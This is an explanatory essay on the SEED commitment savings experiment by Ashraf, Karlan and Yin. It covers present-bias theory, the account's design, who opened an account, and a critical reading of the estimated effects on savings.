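# "Tying Odysseus to the Mast": the SEED commitment savings experiment

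## Why a person might lock up their own savings, and the account that was tested

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, is an economics paper about a savings account that paid its holders nothing extra for giving up access to their own money. In 2003 they had a rural bank in the Philippines offer the account, called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits), to randomly chosen clients. More than a quarter of those who got the offer opened an account, and average savings rose among the clients assigned to receive the offer. The title refers to the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. He knows that once he hears them he will want to go to them, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and tells them beforehand to pull the ropes tighter if he begs for release. Economists had used the scene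 before. Strotz took the lines about the ropes as the epigraph for *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), and Schelling opened *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980) with the Sirens.

In standard economic theory, a saver with stable preferences has no obvious reason to lock up her own money. If she wants today to leave it alone until Christmas, she will still want that in October, so an ordinary account will do. If the locked account pays the same interest, nothing compensates her for the restriction either. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009) observe in *Commitment Contracts*, a review of the field, that such a person is at best indifferent to tying her own hands, and will decline if she is even a little uncertain about the future. Someone who asks for the lock therefore seems to expect that she will later want something other than what she now plans, even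 though she will have learned nothing new. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. A commitment device is an arrangement by which people restrict or penalize some of their own later options in order to hold to a plan. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) called such devices "smoking guns" because time-consistent preferences cannot explain them.

It is only a clue, though, because whether an arrangement is a commitment device depends on the person's motive rather than its terms, as Bryan and colleagues stress. A locked account also keeps money away from a spouse or a cousin, and J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, a summary of the experiment from a poverty research centre, lists family control alongside self-control as a problem that SEED might ease. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) point out in *Present Bias* that illiquid assets usually pay a premium,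 so people may buy them for the return rather than to restrain themselves. That motive cannot explain the choice of SEED, which paid 4 percent a year, the same as the bank's ordinary savings accounts. The bank's time deposits paid 4.5 to 4.8 percent to anyone who could put in 10,000 pesos (about $200).

### How a preference reverses as a date gets closer

Strotz asked whether a person who is free to reconsider a plan will stick to it even when everything turns out as she expected. He distinguished a future event's calendar date from its distance from the present, which earlier writers had mostly not done. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because that is her birthday, or because it is tomorrow. Her birthday stays on the same date, but it gets closer every day, and any weight that depends on distance changes as it does. Strotz showed that a person will keep to her plan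 if she discounts all future dates at a constant rate, which he called the harmony case. The relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a division of spending between the two years that looked right in 1956 still looks right a year later. With any other pattern of discounting, she will generally want to revise her plan.

A person who notices this about herself can precommit, by ruling out later options or attaching a penalty to them. Or she can plan consistently, by rejecting every plan she knows she will break and choosing the best of the rest. Strotz gave two examples of precommitment. One was Christmas Clubs, savings plans whose poor returns made them hard to justify otherwise. The other was his own decision to take his salary over twelve months when he could have taken it over nine and earned the interest.

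In 1997 Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, brought into the study of saving the formula that most later work uses. He took it from Phelps and Pollak, who had written it down in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and he named it quasi-hyperbolic discounting. At date t a person values a stream of satisfactions u as

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

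The factor δ is ordinary discounting, the same for each period of delay. The extra factor β multiplies everything in the future. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to Strotz's harmony case. If β is below 1, the person has present bias, which means she gives extra weight to whatever is immediate.

Laibson drew his illustrative curve with β = 0.6 and δ = 0.99, which gives successive periods weights of 1, 0.594, 0.588, 0.582 and so on. Delaying a pleasure from now to the next period reduces its value by about 41 percent, and each further period of delay reduces it by another 1 percent. A person therefore gives the next two periods nearly equal weight today, but when the first of them arrives, it gets a weight of 1 and the second gets 0.594.

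Impatience at a constant rate cannot explain the same behavior. In their 2015 retrospective, O'Donoghue and Rabin consider a person who discounts at a constant rate and cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow. Compounded over a year, that preference gives a day twelve months away only 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, of today's weight. Nobody cares forty times as much about now as about next year, so a constant rate cannot describe people who show any noticeable impatience from one day to the next.

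### A worked example

Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1, so that all discounting comes from present bias. On a certain day, a saver can spend her savings and get 200 units of satisfaction, or wait one more period and get 300. The amounts are not in pesos because the model discounts satisfaction according to when she enjoys it, regardless of when the money changes hands.

Well in advance, both options lie in the future, so β reduces the value of both. Spending is worth 0.6 × 200 = 120 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 300 = 180, so she plans to wait. When the day comes, spending is immediate and counts in full, while the value of waiting is still multiplied by 0.6. Spending is now worth 200 and waiting 180, so she spends, even though she has learned nothing new and made no arithmetic mistake.

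Her response depends on what she foresees. A sophisticated saver knows her own β, so she can tell in advance that an open account will bring her 120 and a locked one 180. At the values she assigns in advance, she would give up anything less than 60 to get the lock. On the day itself she would pay to be rid of it, as Odysseus pulled at his ropes, because it holds her to 180 when she could have 200.

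A naive saver, by contrast, believes that her β will be 1 from tomorrow on, so she expects to compare 200 with 300 and choose to wait. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) gave the first formal model of the case in between, a partially naive person who believes her β is somewhere between its true value and 1. Suppose this saver believes that hers is 0.7. She expects to wait, because on the day waiting would be worth 210 to her and spending 200. She knows she has a weakness and underestimates it by only 0.1, but the lock still looks pointless to her. It would look pointless at any believed β above two thirds, where 300β equals 200. If she believed her β was 0.65, she would foresee the lapse and want the lock as much as the sophisticated saver does.

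So demand for a lock is evidence of foresight as well as of bias. Schilbach (2020), in *Psychology and Economics*, a lecture course at MIT, lists four conditions that must hold for a commitment device to help someone: she has a self-control problem, she is at least partly aware of it, the device works, and she believes it works. A client who turns the lock down may have no present bias, or she may have a strong one and not know it. We therefore cannot infer the share of people who have the problem from the share who accept such an account.

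*Temptation and Self-Control* (Gul and Pesendorfer, 2001) derives a demand for commitment without any change in preferences. In its model, a person ranks whole menus of options and may prefer a shorter menu because resisting a tempting item takes effort. A diner who would order the fish anyway may still pick a restaurant that serves no steak, and a saver may want her money out of reach just to avoid the strain of not spending it. Ashraf and colleagues took demand for their account as support for either theory, or both.

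### What a lock costs

Strotz was puzzled that people precommit so seldom. He attributed this to risk and uncertainty, since people do not know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, and they are also willing to give something up to keep their options open.

The example can carry this as well. Suppose that with probability p an emergency arrives on the day and makes spending now worth 600. With a lock that never opens, the saver gets the 300 from waiting whatever happens, which she values in advance at 180. Without a lock she spends in either event, and in advance that is worth

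p × 360 + (1 − p) × 120 = 120 + 240p

Locking up the money is better only if 180 exceeds 120 + 240p, where p is the chance of an emergency, which means p must be below 0.25. Above that, even a saver who has strong present bias and is fully aware of it does better to keep her money accessible.

A saver with no present bias would already make the right choice, waiting in normal times and spending in an emergency, so the lock can only get in her way. She is indifferent to it if p is zero and declines it if p is any higher. The partially naive saver who believes her β is 0.7 expects to behave the same way, so she declines too.

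Letting savers withdraw in emergencies reduces the trade-off, so much depends on the bank's withdrawal rules. If the bank allowed withdrawals in half of all emergencies, the threshold for p in the example would rise from 0.25 to 0.4. If it allowed them in every emergency and at no other time, the sophisticated saver would want the account at any p below 1.

### The SEED account

The Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the island of Mindanao, offered the SEED account. Each client who opened one set a goal, which was either a month when she expected a large expense, such as school fees, Christmas or a local fiesta, or a sum, such as the price of a new roof. She could not change the goal afterward, and the bank would not release her money until she had reached it. Of the 202 clients who opened accounts, 140 chose a date and 62 an amount. (A later passage of the paper gives 147 date-based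 accounts, which together with the 62 amount-based accounts would exceed 202.)

The contract allowed three exceptions. A medical emergency required a hospital bill, a death in the family required a death certificate, and a move out of the bank's area required a document from a local official. Nobody used any of them in the first six months. The exceptions covered some of the emergencies in the example above, but a failed harvest or a lost job would not have allowed a saver to withdraw early.

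An amount-based goal gives the client a reason to keep depositing, because the money stays in the bank until the balance reaches the goal, whereas a date arrives whatever the client does. Ashraf and colleagues therefore guessed that the amount-based goal was the stronger device, but they noted that a client could get around it by borrowing the missing sum from a friend for five minutes, reaching the goal on paper, and withdrawing everything. They saw no sign that anyone did this. The amount-based goal is also riskier, since a client whose income stops has no date on which the money will be released.

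SEED restricted withdrawals but required no deposits after the opening one, which had a minimum of 100 pesos, about $2. The median household in the sample earned 350 pesos a day. The lock protects money already in the account from a later temptation to spend it. It does not help on payday, when the client must choose again between spending her cash and taking it to the bank, and present bias affects that choice just as strongly. Laibson built the same limit into his model. His consumers can lock up money they hold, but they cannot sign a contract that forces them to save out of next year's income. He argued that they would renegotiate it when the time came and that American courts would not enforce the penalty. Ashraf and colleagues contrast their account with Save More Tomorrow, an American pension plan that Benartzi and Thaler designed to increase deposits. Employees agreed in advance to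 put part of their future pay rises into retirement savings, with the right to back out. Those in the plan went from saving 3.5 percent of income to 13.6 percent in 40 months.

Two optional features of SEED were meant to encourage deposits. For a small fee, clients could buy a "ganansiya" box, a piggy bank with a lock to which only the bank had the key. They could put in small sums every day and take the box to the branch now and then. Of the 202 clients, 167 bought one. The box is easy to break open, so the barrier was mostly psychological. The other option was an automatic transfer from the client's ordinary account. Only 2 of the 202 took it, although focus groups had suggested that people would want it. Many clients said they did not use their ordinary accounts regularly enough for a transfer to be useful, and few had wages paid straight into the bank, so the low take-up should not be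 read as a lack of foresight.

Every client was also encouraged to name a purpose for her savings, which went on the bank's form and on a "Commitment Savings Certificate" that she took home. Nearly half, 95 of the 202, were saving for Christmas, a birthday, a graduation or some other celebration. Another 41 named education, 20 a house or a plot of land, and 20 capital for a business. Naming a purpose may itself raise savings, because people are more reluctant to dip into money they have set aside for something in particular, a habit economists call mental accounting. SEED combined a restriction on withdrawals with a named purpose and, for most clients, a savings box. The experiment did not vary these features separately, and "Tying Odysseus to the Mast" leaves open which of them raised savings.

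### The sample and the three groups

The experiment began with 4,001 adults who already had savings accounts at two Green Bank branches around the city of Butuan and whose addresses the researchers could identify. The researchers randomly assigned half to be offered a SEED account, a quarter to a marketing group and a quarter to a control group.

They then drew 3,154 of these clients at random for a household survey, and the survey team found and interviewed 1,777: 842 from the group assigned to the offer, 466 from the marketing group and 469 from the control group. The analysis uses these 1,777 clients, and the bank approached nobody else with the account or the marketing visit. Most of the people the team could not find had moved away. Those it found had somewhat more in the bank (509 pesos on average, against 431), and more of them had used their accounts in the past six months (36 percent,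 against 29). The results therefore describe the bank's more settled and active clients. This does not by itself invalidate the comparison between groups, because the interviewers did not know which group each client was in. They reached 58 percent of the clients assigned to the offer, 60 percent of the marketing group and 54 percent of the control group, and Ashraf and colleagues judged the differences not significant.

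About a month after the survey, marketers hired by the bank and trained by the researchers visited clients at home or at work. They talked about why saving matters, asked what the client wanted to save for, and stressed that even small amounts count. They then presented SEED to the group assigned to the offer. The marketing group heard the same script up to that point. Its members also set goals, wrote them on a certificate and discussed how to reach them, but they had only their existing accounts to save in. The control group got no visit. Visits from bankers are unusual in Butuan, and the researchers included the marketing group to measure whether the visit itself might move people to save.

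The design also required the bank to turn away clients in the other two groups who had heard of SEED and wanted it. Staff were to explain that a lottery had picked the clients for a trial period and that everyone could have the account later. By the bank's count, they did so fewer than ten times. One person in the control group, a relative of the bank's owners, did open an account, and the researchers dropped that person from the analysis.

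## Who opened the account: the survey answers and the choice

About a month before the bank's marketers visited, the survey team asked each client to imagine winning a cash prize in a local lottery and to choose between 200 pesos now and 250 in a month. If she chose the 200, the interviewer raised the later sum to 300. If she still chose the 200, the interviewer asked how much it would take to make her wait. After other questions, 10 to 15 minutes later, the interviewer went through the same amounts again, this time with a choice between receiving the money in six months or in seven. Ashraf and colleagues separated the two rounds so that clients would think again instead of repeating their earlier answers to be consistent.

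A client's answers are present-biased if she would take a smaller sum now over a larger one in a month, but would wait the extra month for the larger sum when both dates are far off. The table sorts the 1,762 respondents by how large a sum would persuade them to wait.

| | Six v. seven months: waits for 250 | Waits for 300 | Wants more than 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Now v. one month: waits for 250** | 606 | 126 | 73 |
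| **Waits for 300** | 206 | 146 | 59 |
| **Wants more than 300** | 154 | 93 | 299 |

The 453 clients below the diagonal were more patient about the distant month than about the near one, and the 258 above it were less patient about the distant month. Ashraf and colleagues compared the sums named by each of the 299 clients who turned down 300 pesos both times. With these clients included, 27.5 percent of the sample gave present-biased answers and 19.8 percent reversed the other way. By subtraction, about 30 of the 299 gave present-biased answers and about 90 reversed the other way.

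The ratio is therefore about 1.4 to 1, or just under 1.8 to 1 if we leave out the 299. Ashraf and colleagues write in one place that nearly twice as many clients reversed in the present-biased direction, and in another that more than twice as many did, which neither count supports. They use the ratio to argue that the answers are more than noise, and even 1.4 to 1 is too lopsided to be chance among more than 800 people. But if mistakes are equally common in both directions, and everyone who reversed in the opposite direction did so by mistake, then mistakes also account for 19.8 of the 27.5 percentage points on the present-biased side. Only 7.7 percent of clients would then really be present-biased, a little over a quarter of those who got the label.

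### Who accepted the offer

Of the 842 clients assigned to the offer, 710 received it and 202 opened an account. That is 28.4 percent of those who received the offer and 24 percent of those assigned to it. The 28.4 percent figure is a better measure of how attractive the account was, but the 24 percent figure is the right one for comparing the randomized groups, because all 842 clients were randomly assigned to the offer. In the analysis of take-up, 31 percent of the women and 24 percent of the men opened an account.

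Ashraf and colleagues then examined which clients accepted, holding constant income, education, household makeup and how impatient each client was over each pair of dates. Women who gave present-biased answers were 15.8 percentage points more likely to open an account. The standard error is 8.5 points, so the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 32 points. For men the difference was 4.6 points with a standard error of 9.8, which is compatible with no effect or with one as large as the women's.

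It is unclear whether the sexes differ. When Ashraf and colleagues pooled men and women in one regression, present-biased answers raised take-up by 19.1 percentage points more among women than among men, a difference significant at the 5 percent level. But the separate estimates are only 11.2 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is about 13. *Behavioral Foundations of Microcredit* (Bauer, Chytilova and Morduch, 2012) gives some support for a difference from another setting, where people with present-biased preferences were more likely to do their borrowing through microcredit, and this result also held only for women. Bauer and colleagues suggest that weekly group meetings and fixed installments give borrowers discipline much like that of a contractual savings plan.

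In theory, the link between the answers and the choice should be fairly weak, because a naive client gives the same present-biased answers as a sophisticated one but sees no use for a lock. Ashraf and colleagues point out that noise in the answers weakens the link further. Repeating the calculation above for women gives a rough idea of how much. Among them, 29.2 percent gave present-biased answers and 19.5 percent reversed the other way. If all the opposite reversals were mistakes, and equally many of the present-biased answers were too, only about a third of the women labeled present-biased really were. To produce the 15.8-point gap between the labeled women and the rest, that third would have had to open accounts at a rate nearly 50 percentage points above everyone else's. That seems implausibly large for an account that 31 percent of women accepted. Either many of the opposite reversals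 were not mistakes, or the 15.8-point gap is partly due to chance.

The survey also included the same kind of question about rice and ice cream, but those answers did not predict who opened an account. Women who gave present-biased answers about rice were 7.7 percentage points more likely to open one, and those who gave such answers about ice cream were 4 points more likely, but neither difference was significant. This is awkward because the model of present bias is about enjoying things, not receiving cash, and Ashraf and colleagues had picked ice cream as an ideal temptation. The answers were also not closely related, with a correlation of 0.4 between present-biased answers about money and rice, and 0.2 between money and ice cream. One could reply that a savings account holds money, so the money question comes closest to the decision. Still, because only one of the three goods predicted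 anything, the money result, significant at the 10 percent level, deserves less confidence than it would alone.

Few other characteristics mattered. Clients with some college education were 8.3 percentage points more likely to open an account, and clients who had reversed in the opposite direction were no more or less likely to. Women who were less satisfied with their savings were slightly more likely to give present-biased answers, though this was again significant only at the 10 percent level. This is weak evidence of the self-awareness that the theory requires.

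### Other explanations for the answers

Someone without present bias could still give present-biased answers. Ashraf and colleagues consider four ways this might happen. Their general reply is that none of the four would make a person want their savings locked, whereas present bias and temptation both would. Much of their case therefore depends on the link between present-biased answers and opening the account.

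Noise in the survey answers could be most of the explanation, but not all of it. The imbalance between the two directions counts against noise alone, and so does the link with take-up, since random answers should not predict who opens an account.

Clients may also have misunderstood the questions. Ashraf and colleagues argue that reversals would then be more common among the less educated, and they were not. If anything, women who had been to college gave slightly more present-biased answers. But schooling may be a poor measure of whether someone understands this sort of question. *Revising Commitments* (Giné, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a later experiment in Malawi with a more direct measure, based on whether people left more money for later when waiting paid better. Those who did so more reliably reversed much less often. But people with more than primary schooling were less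 consistent than those with none, so a check based on education would have missed the confusion there.

Distrust could produce the same answers as present bias. A client who doubts that the organizers will ever pay has reason to take 200 pesos today. When both payments are months away, she doubts them equally, so she may as well ask for the larger one. Ashraf and colleagues answer that clients knew and trusted the kind of lottery in the question. Their better argument is that distrust gives nobody a reason to seek commitment. If anything, a person who doubts that promised money will arrive should be wary of an account she cannot withdraw from.

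Cash flow is the explanation that is hardest to dismiss. A client who is short of money this month but expects a harvest or a bonus in six months would want the 200 pesos now and be willing to wait later, without being inconsistent. The survey asked which months brought high and low incomes, and clients in a low month who expected a high one six months later were not more likely to give present-biased answers. But women who had plenty of money now and expected to be short later were 14.8 percentage points more likely to be patient now and impatient later, as the cash-flow explanation predicts. So at least some women did answer with their finances in mind. Some of these opposite reversals were therefore sensible, and real present bias could be more common than the subtraction above suggested. Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the cash-flow explanation precisely, because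 they knew the usual seasons of each client's income but not how risky it was or whether she was short of money on the day of the interview.

### Do people who answer this way change their plans?

Present bias concerns how people change their plans as the date approaches, but the survey took place on a single day. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, distinguishes a static reversal, in which a person answers differently about near and distant dates, from a dynamic reversal, in which the person changes their mind over time. A farmer who always needs cash in the planting month may answer differently about this month and a later month, yet stick to every plan she makes.

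The Malawi experiment measured both. In early 2010 Giné and colleagues interviewed 1,071 couples in tobacco-growing households, seeing husband and wife separately. Each person divided 2,000 kwacha, roughly a month's wages, between two dates 30 days apart by placing 20 beans in two dishes. They did this for a period starting the next day and for another starting 60 days later, at five rates of return for waiting, from 10 to 100 percent. A roll of the dice then determined which one of each couple's choices the researchers would actually pay out. If that choice was about the later period, the researchers returned unannounced, usually 2 to 16 days before the first payment, laid out the person's original division in beans, and offered the chance to change it. They obtained 661 such decisions.

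Static reversals were common. Among pairs of choices that differed by more than one bean, 53 percent were present-biased and 47 percent were future-biased. Of the 661 people, 65 percent changed their planned division. Among those who did, 52 percent moved money to the earlier date and 48 percent moved it to the later one.

People who had made more present-biased choices at the first interview moved more money to the earlier date at the second. Careless choices alone can create that link. Someone who places beans at random and happens to put few on the earlier date in the distant period will look present-biased, and will probably put more there on the next random try. Giné and colleagues therefore measured each person's present bias only from choices that the dice had not picked. The link survived but was modest. A person one standard deviation more present-biased moved about 60 kwacha more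 to the earlier date, out of 2,000. The researchers had also randomized the timing of the visit. People visited within six days of the first payment moved about 125 kwacha more towards it than people visited earlier, as present bias predicts.

For about a third of those revisited, present-biased choices also did not predict a change of plan. These people had responded more strongly to the rate of return in the distant period than in the near one, which suggests that money was worth different amounts to them at different times of year. This is the same cash-flow problem, and the SEED survey had no comparable way to identify such people. Malawian farmers in the hungry season differ from Philippine bank clients, and the earliest payment in Malawi was a day away, which probably weakened the results. But even with real money and ten choices per person, the answers predicted changes of plan only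 loosely. A few hypothetical questions are unlikely to do better, so "present-biased" in the SEED results is best read as "somewhat more likely to be present-biased."

### Keeping money from the household

Women in Butuan generally run the household's finances. In an earlier survey of the area, Ashraf found that the wife held the money in 84 percent of households and budgeted it in 75 percent. Ashraf and colleagues suggest that this is why present-biased answers were linked to opening an account particularly among women. Men may be just as present-biased, but women have more chances to notice the problem and more responsibility for solving it.

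Another possibility is that women wanted to keep the money out of reach of their husbands or relatives. Economists had already explained some savings clubs this way. In a rotating savings association, members pay in regularly and take turns collecting the pot. Anderson and Baland had found that married women were much more likely than others to join one, and that their participation first rose and then fell with the share of household income they earned.

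SEED does not fit this pattern well. Married women were about 8 percentage points less likely than single women to open an account, a difference that is not significant but is in the opposite direction from the pattern. A woman's share of household income did not predict opening either. The bank already barred spouses from each other's individual accounts, so a wife did not need SEED just to stop her husband from making withdrawals. SEED also stopped her from withdrawing the money herself, which would help if her husband was likely to talk or pressure her into it. Single women might have had a similar reason. Most of them live with extended families, and a daughter may want savings that the head of the household cannot ask for. Comparing them with clients who lived with no other adult would help to settle this, but the take-up analysis included only 34 such clients.

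*Female Empowerment* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin 2010), first titled "Tying Husbands to the Mast," gives more evidence for the household reading. It uses a survey conducted a year after the offer, which reached 92 percent of the original sample. Respondents said who in the household made nine kinds of decision, from market shopping and expensive purchases to schooling and the number of children. Each answer scored 0 if the spouse decided, 1 if the couple decided together and 2 if the respondent decided. Among married women, the offer of SEED raised the simple average of these scores by 0.14 standard deviations and a statistically weighted index of them by 0.25 standard deviations.

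Most of the gain in say over household decisions went to women who had less than the median before the experiment. Their households also spent about 1,460 pesos more on goods such as washing machines, sewing machines and irons, nearly double what similar households in the control group spent. Married men who got the offer gained no say.

It is less certain that the account itself did this. The marketing group had the same visit and set goals in the same way, and its final scores did not differ significantly from those of the women offered SEED on either index. Since the first survey, the simple average had fallen in all three groups, but only about half as far among the women offered SEED and in the marketing group as in the control group. The visit may well have had an effect of its own. A bank employee came to the door, asked for the wife by name and insisted that she choose the savings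 goal herself, and a few husbands tried to choose it for her. Ashraf and colleagues think that both the visit and the account mattered, but their sample was too small to separate their effects.

Some women met resistance at home. The working-paper version of *Female Empowerment* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin 2006) reports that one woman who missed her goal said her husband "would not let her save" because they needed to be able to get at the money. Another described constant quarrels with her husband because the savings would be out of reach if something urgent came up. These remarks show that some husbands disliked the restriction on withdrawals, but a woman who wanted to restrain only herself could have had the same quarrel. Of the 149 account holders who explained why they had made no withdrawal, only one mentioned an argument with a spouse, while 43 said they had been unable to save.

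Even if the account did give women more say, they may not have opened it for that purpose. A woman might open it to stop herself from spending the Christmas money and discover only later that it also gave her a reason to refuse when her husband asked for cash. The estimates are also averages over every married woman assigned to the offer, most of whom never opened an account, so they do not describe the women who did. The same survey also contains evidence for the self-control explanation. Among women who had given present-biased answers, those offered SEED were more likely to describe themselves as disciplined savers and less likely to say that they never saved, although these are self-reports rather than measured balances.

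Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the account could serve both purposes, and their data are consistent with that. To learn how much the household motive contributed, we would want to know whether women who had little say in household decisions before the offer were more likely to accept it. The first survey included questions about who made decisions at home, but the published analysis of take-up does not use the answers as predictors.

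## What the randomized comparison found about savings

Ashraf and colleagues measured savings from the bank's records instead of asking clients. They added up each client's balances at the Green Bank, in both SEED and ordinary accounts, in July 2003, before the marketers' visits, and again six and twelve months later. They compared the average change across the three groups. The SEED group includes all 842 clients assigned to the offer, whether or not they opened a SEED account. The table gives the differences in pesos, with standard errors in parentheses.

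| Difference in average change | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| **SEED group v. control group** | 235 (102) | 411 (244) |
| **Marketing group v. control group** | 185 (147) | 124 (153) |
| **SEED group v. marketing group** | 50 (156) | 288 (229) |

After a year, the offer had raised average savings by 411 pesos, or about $8. This was about 82 percent of the SEED group's average starting balance of 503 pesos, a large percentage mainly because the balances were small. The gain equaled 2.7 percent of an average household's monthly income. At the time, a visit to the doctor cost about $3, and a month's rice for a family of five cost about $20.

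The twelve-month estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −70 to 890 pesos. The six-month estimate is smaller but more precise. It is 2.3 times its standard error, which makes it significant at the 5 percent level, although the journal article marks it as significant only at the 10 percent level.

### The effect on those who opened an account

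Only 24 percent of the SEED group, or 202 clients, opened an account. If the offer changed savings only through the account, its average effect on those clients was 411 / 0.24, or about 1,715 pesos. But if the marketer's visit also led some clients who turned down SEED to put more into their ordinary accounts, this figure wrongly includes their gains. The marketing group also had the visit, and a comparison with that group gives 288 / 0.24, or about 1,200 pesos.

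There is another reason to think 1,715 is too high. Ashraf and colleagues also estimated that without SEED, the account holders' balances would have fallen by 674 pesos on average. But their figures imply that account holders had only about 540 pesos at the start, and a savings balance cannot fall below zero. The control group probably did worse than usual by chance, or the offer affected people who never opened an account. Ashraf and colleagues call the figure an approximation.

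### The account or the visit

After six months, the marketing group had gained almost as much over the control group as the SEED group had. By twelve months, the SEED group was ahead of the marketing group by 288 pesos, but the difference is not statistically significant. We therefore cannot tell from the averages whether the account raised savings more than a visit from a banker did.

To reduce the influence of a few large balances, Ashraf and colleagues also counted how many clients had raised their savings by more than 20 percent. SEED clients were 10.1 percentage points more likely to have done so than the control group and 6.4 points more likely than the marketing group. The second difference, which has a standard error of 2.1 points, is the best evidence in the trial that the account had an effect beyond that of the marketing visit.

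This result is weaker than it looks, though, because the opening deposit alone could put a client over the 20 percent threshold. The minimum deposit was 100 pesos, and the average client had started with about 500. A client with 400 pesos who opened a SEED account with new cash and never used it again would count as a success. Ashraf and colleagues do not report how many clients crossed the threshold this way, but half of the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit.

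### Small typical gains and a few very large ones

Cai and Rafi (2024), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, a paper on how to divide participants between the groups of an experiment, reanalyzed the SEED data as an example of outcomes with extreme values. Their figures show that the average is so imprecise because a few clients gained far more than the rest. To the nearest hundred pesos, the median change in balance over the year in the SEED group was zero, and nine in ten clients gained about 500 pesos or less. The gain was 8,500 pesos at the 99th percentile and 102,300 at the 99.9th. The standard deviation was 6,093 pesos, twelve times the average starting balance.

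One or more clients must therefore have gained at least about 102,300 pesos. In a group of 842, one gain of that size adds about 120 pesos to the average, nearly 30 percent of the estimated effect. The largest SEED balances that Ashraf and colleagues mention were around 10,000 pesos, so most of this client's money was probably in an ordinary account she could draw on at any time.

To deal with the extremes, Ashraf and colleagues ranked the clients in each group by how much their balances had changed and compared clients at the same rank. The table gives the differences after twelve months, in pesos.

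| Rank within group | SEED v. control | Marketing v. control | SEED v. marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10th percentile** | 317 | 327 | −10 |
| **20th** | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **30th** | 107 | 101 | 6 |
| **40th** | 43 | 30 | 13 |
| **Median** | 62 | 22 | 40 |
| **60th** | 38 | 23 | 15 |
| **70th** | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| **80th** | 66 | 4 | 62 |
| **90th** | 437 | 265 | 172 |

The median change in balance over the year was 62 pesos higher in the SEED group than in the control group, a difference of less than a fifth of a typical household's daily income. This was mostly because the median balance fell in the control group while it stayed about the same in the SEED group.

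Near the bottom of each distribution, where balances fell most, the marketing group did as well as the SEED group, which also complicates the case for the account. Ashraf and colleagues write that marketing had no effect of its own, but its gains at the 10th and 30th percentiles are significant in their table. Any advantage of SEED over the marketing visit alone is in the upper half of the distribution.

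The journal's version of this table contains errors, so it is hard to say which of these differences are statistically significant. The 62-peso difference at the median has a standard error of 142, which would make it indistinguishable from zero, yet three stars mark it as significant at the 1 percent level. The 60th and 70th percentiles have the same problem. The marketing group's gain of 265 pesos at the 90th percentile has the opposite problem, with a standard error of 19 but no stars. The stars, the standard errors, or both are wrong, though the sizes of the differences may still be right.

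### How clients used the account

Half of the 202 accounts still held only the opening 100 pesos after a year. Ashraf and colleagues later estimated that about a third of account holders used SEED regularly, or roughly 10 percent of the clients offered it. This is unsurprising, since the account required no further deposits.

Almost all clients who reached their goal date or amount kept their money in SEED. Within the year, 110 date-based accounts matured, and clients rolled over 109 of them. Only 6 of the 62 clients with an amount-based goal reached it, and all six put their savings into a new SEED account. Some balances had reached as much as 10,000 pesos by then, enough for a time deposit at a higher rate, so these clients gave up interest by staying in SEED.

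Leaving money in the account is good evidence that clients with large balances valued something about the account. It is weaker evidence for a client with 100 pesos, who may have thought the money not worth a trip to the bank. When Ashraf and colleagues asked 149 account holders why they had made no withdrawal, 51 answered that the term was not over, 13 had forgotten about the account, 8 cited inconvenience, and only 3 said they had rolled the money over. A further 42 had made withdrawals; 26 of them had spent the money on their original goal and 14 on something else.

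### Which clients gained

The offer seems to have worked mainly for people who were not already saving. Among clients who had not used their accounts in the six months before the trial, it raised balances by 676 pesos, with a standard error of 328. For clients who had been active, the estimate was 738 pesos lower, or slightly below zero. This is plausible, since people who already save regularly have less need of help. But the difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and Ashraf and colleagues tested whether the effect varied with each of six characteristics. If none of the six mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one reaching that level would still be about 47 percent.

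None of the other five did. The estimated gain was 443 pesos smaller for women than for men, with a standard error of 484, although women were the group in which present-biased answers had predicted who opened an account. The estimates for education and household income were just as imprecise.

Clients who had given present-biased answers gained an estimated 244 pesos more from the offer than those who had not. The standard error was 471, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 680 pesos less to 1,170 more. The theory does not clearly predict the direction of the difference. A sophisticated client with present bias should benefit most, because she would save little without the restriction on withdrawals and knows how to use it. A partially naive client may understand her problem well enough to open the account but not foresee that she will keep putting off deposits. Ashraf and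 colleagues found that SEED balances varied more among account holders with present-biased answers than among the rest, which is what a mixture of these two types would produce. Still, the trial does not show that the account raised savings by overcoming present bias. An account that worked by reminding clients to save, or by labeling the money, could have produced the same averages.

### Whether the savings were new

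Clients could have moved money into SEED from other savings rather than saving more, which economists call crowd-out. The 411-peso figure covers all of a client's accounts at the bank, so transfers between them cannot inflate it. Balances outside SEED rose by 221 pesos more in the SEED group than in the control group, and Ashraf and colleagues suggest that opening the account may have encouraged other saving too.

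That leaves about 190 of the 411 pesos in SEED, or roughly 800 pesos for each account opened. The other 221 pesos, more than half of the estimated effect, were in accounts without a lock. They could be a spillover from SEED, a result of the visit, or due to one or two large depositors. The standard error is 228 pesos, so the true effect on these accounts could also be zero. The confidence interval extends to a fall of about 225 pesos, which would be enough to offset the 190 pesos in SEED.

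Clients might also have drawn on savings outside the bank. To check, Ashraf and colleagues asked about all of the household's savings in the survey a year after the offer. Total household savings grew by 766 pesos less in the SEED group than in the control group (standard error 1,841), and formal savings held by other members of the household grew by 958 pesos less (standard error 913). Ashraf and colleagues conclude that the account did not crowd out other savings, but the survey was too imprecise to detect a shift of 400 pesos in either direction.

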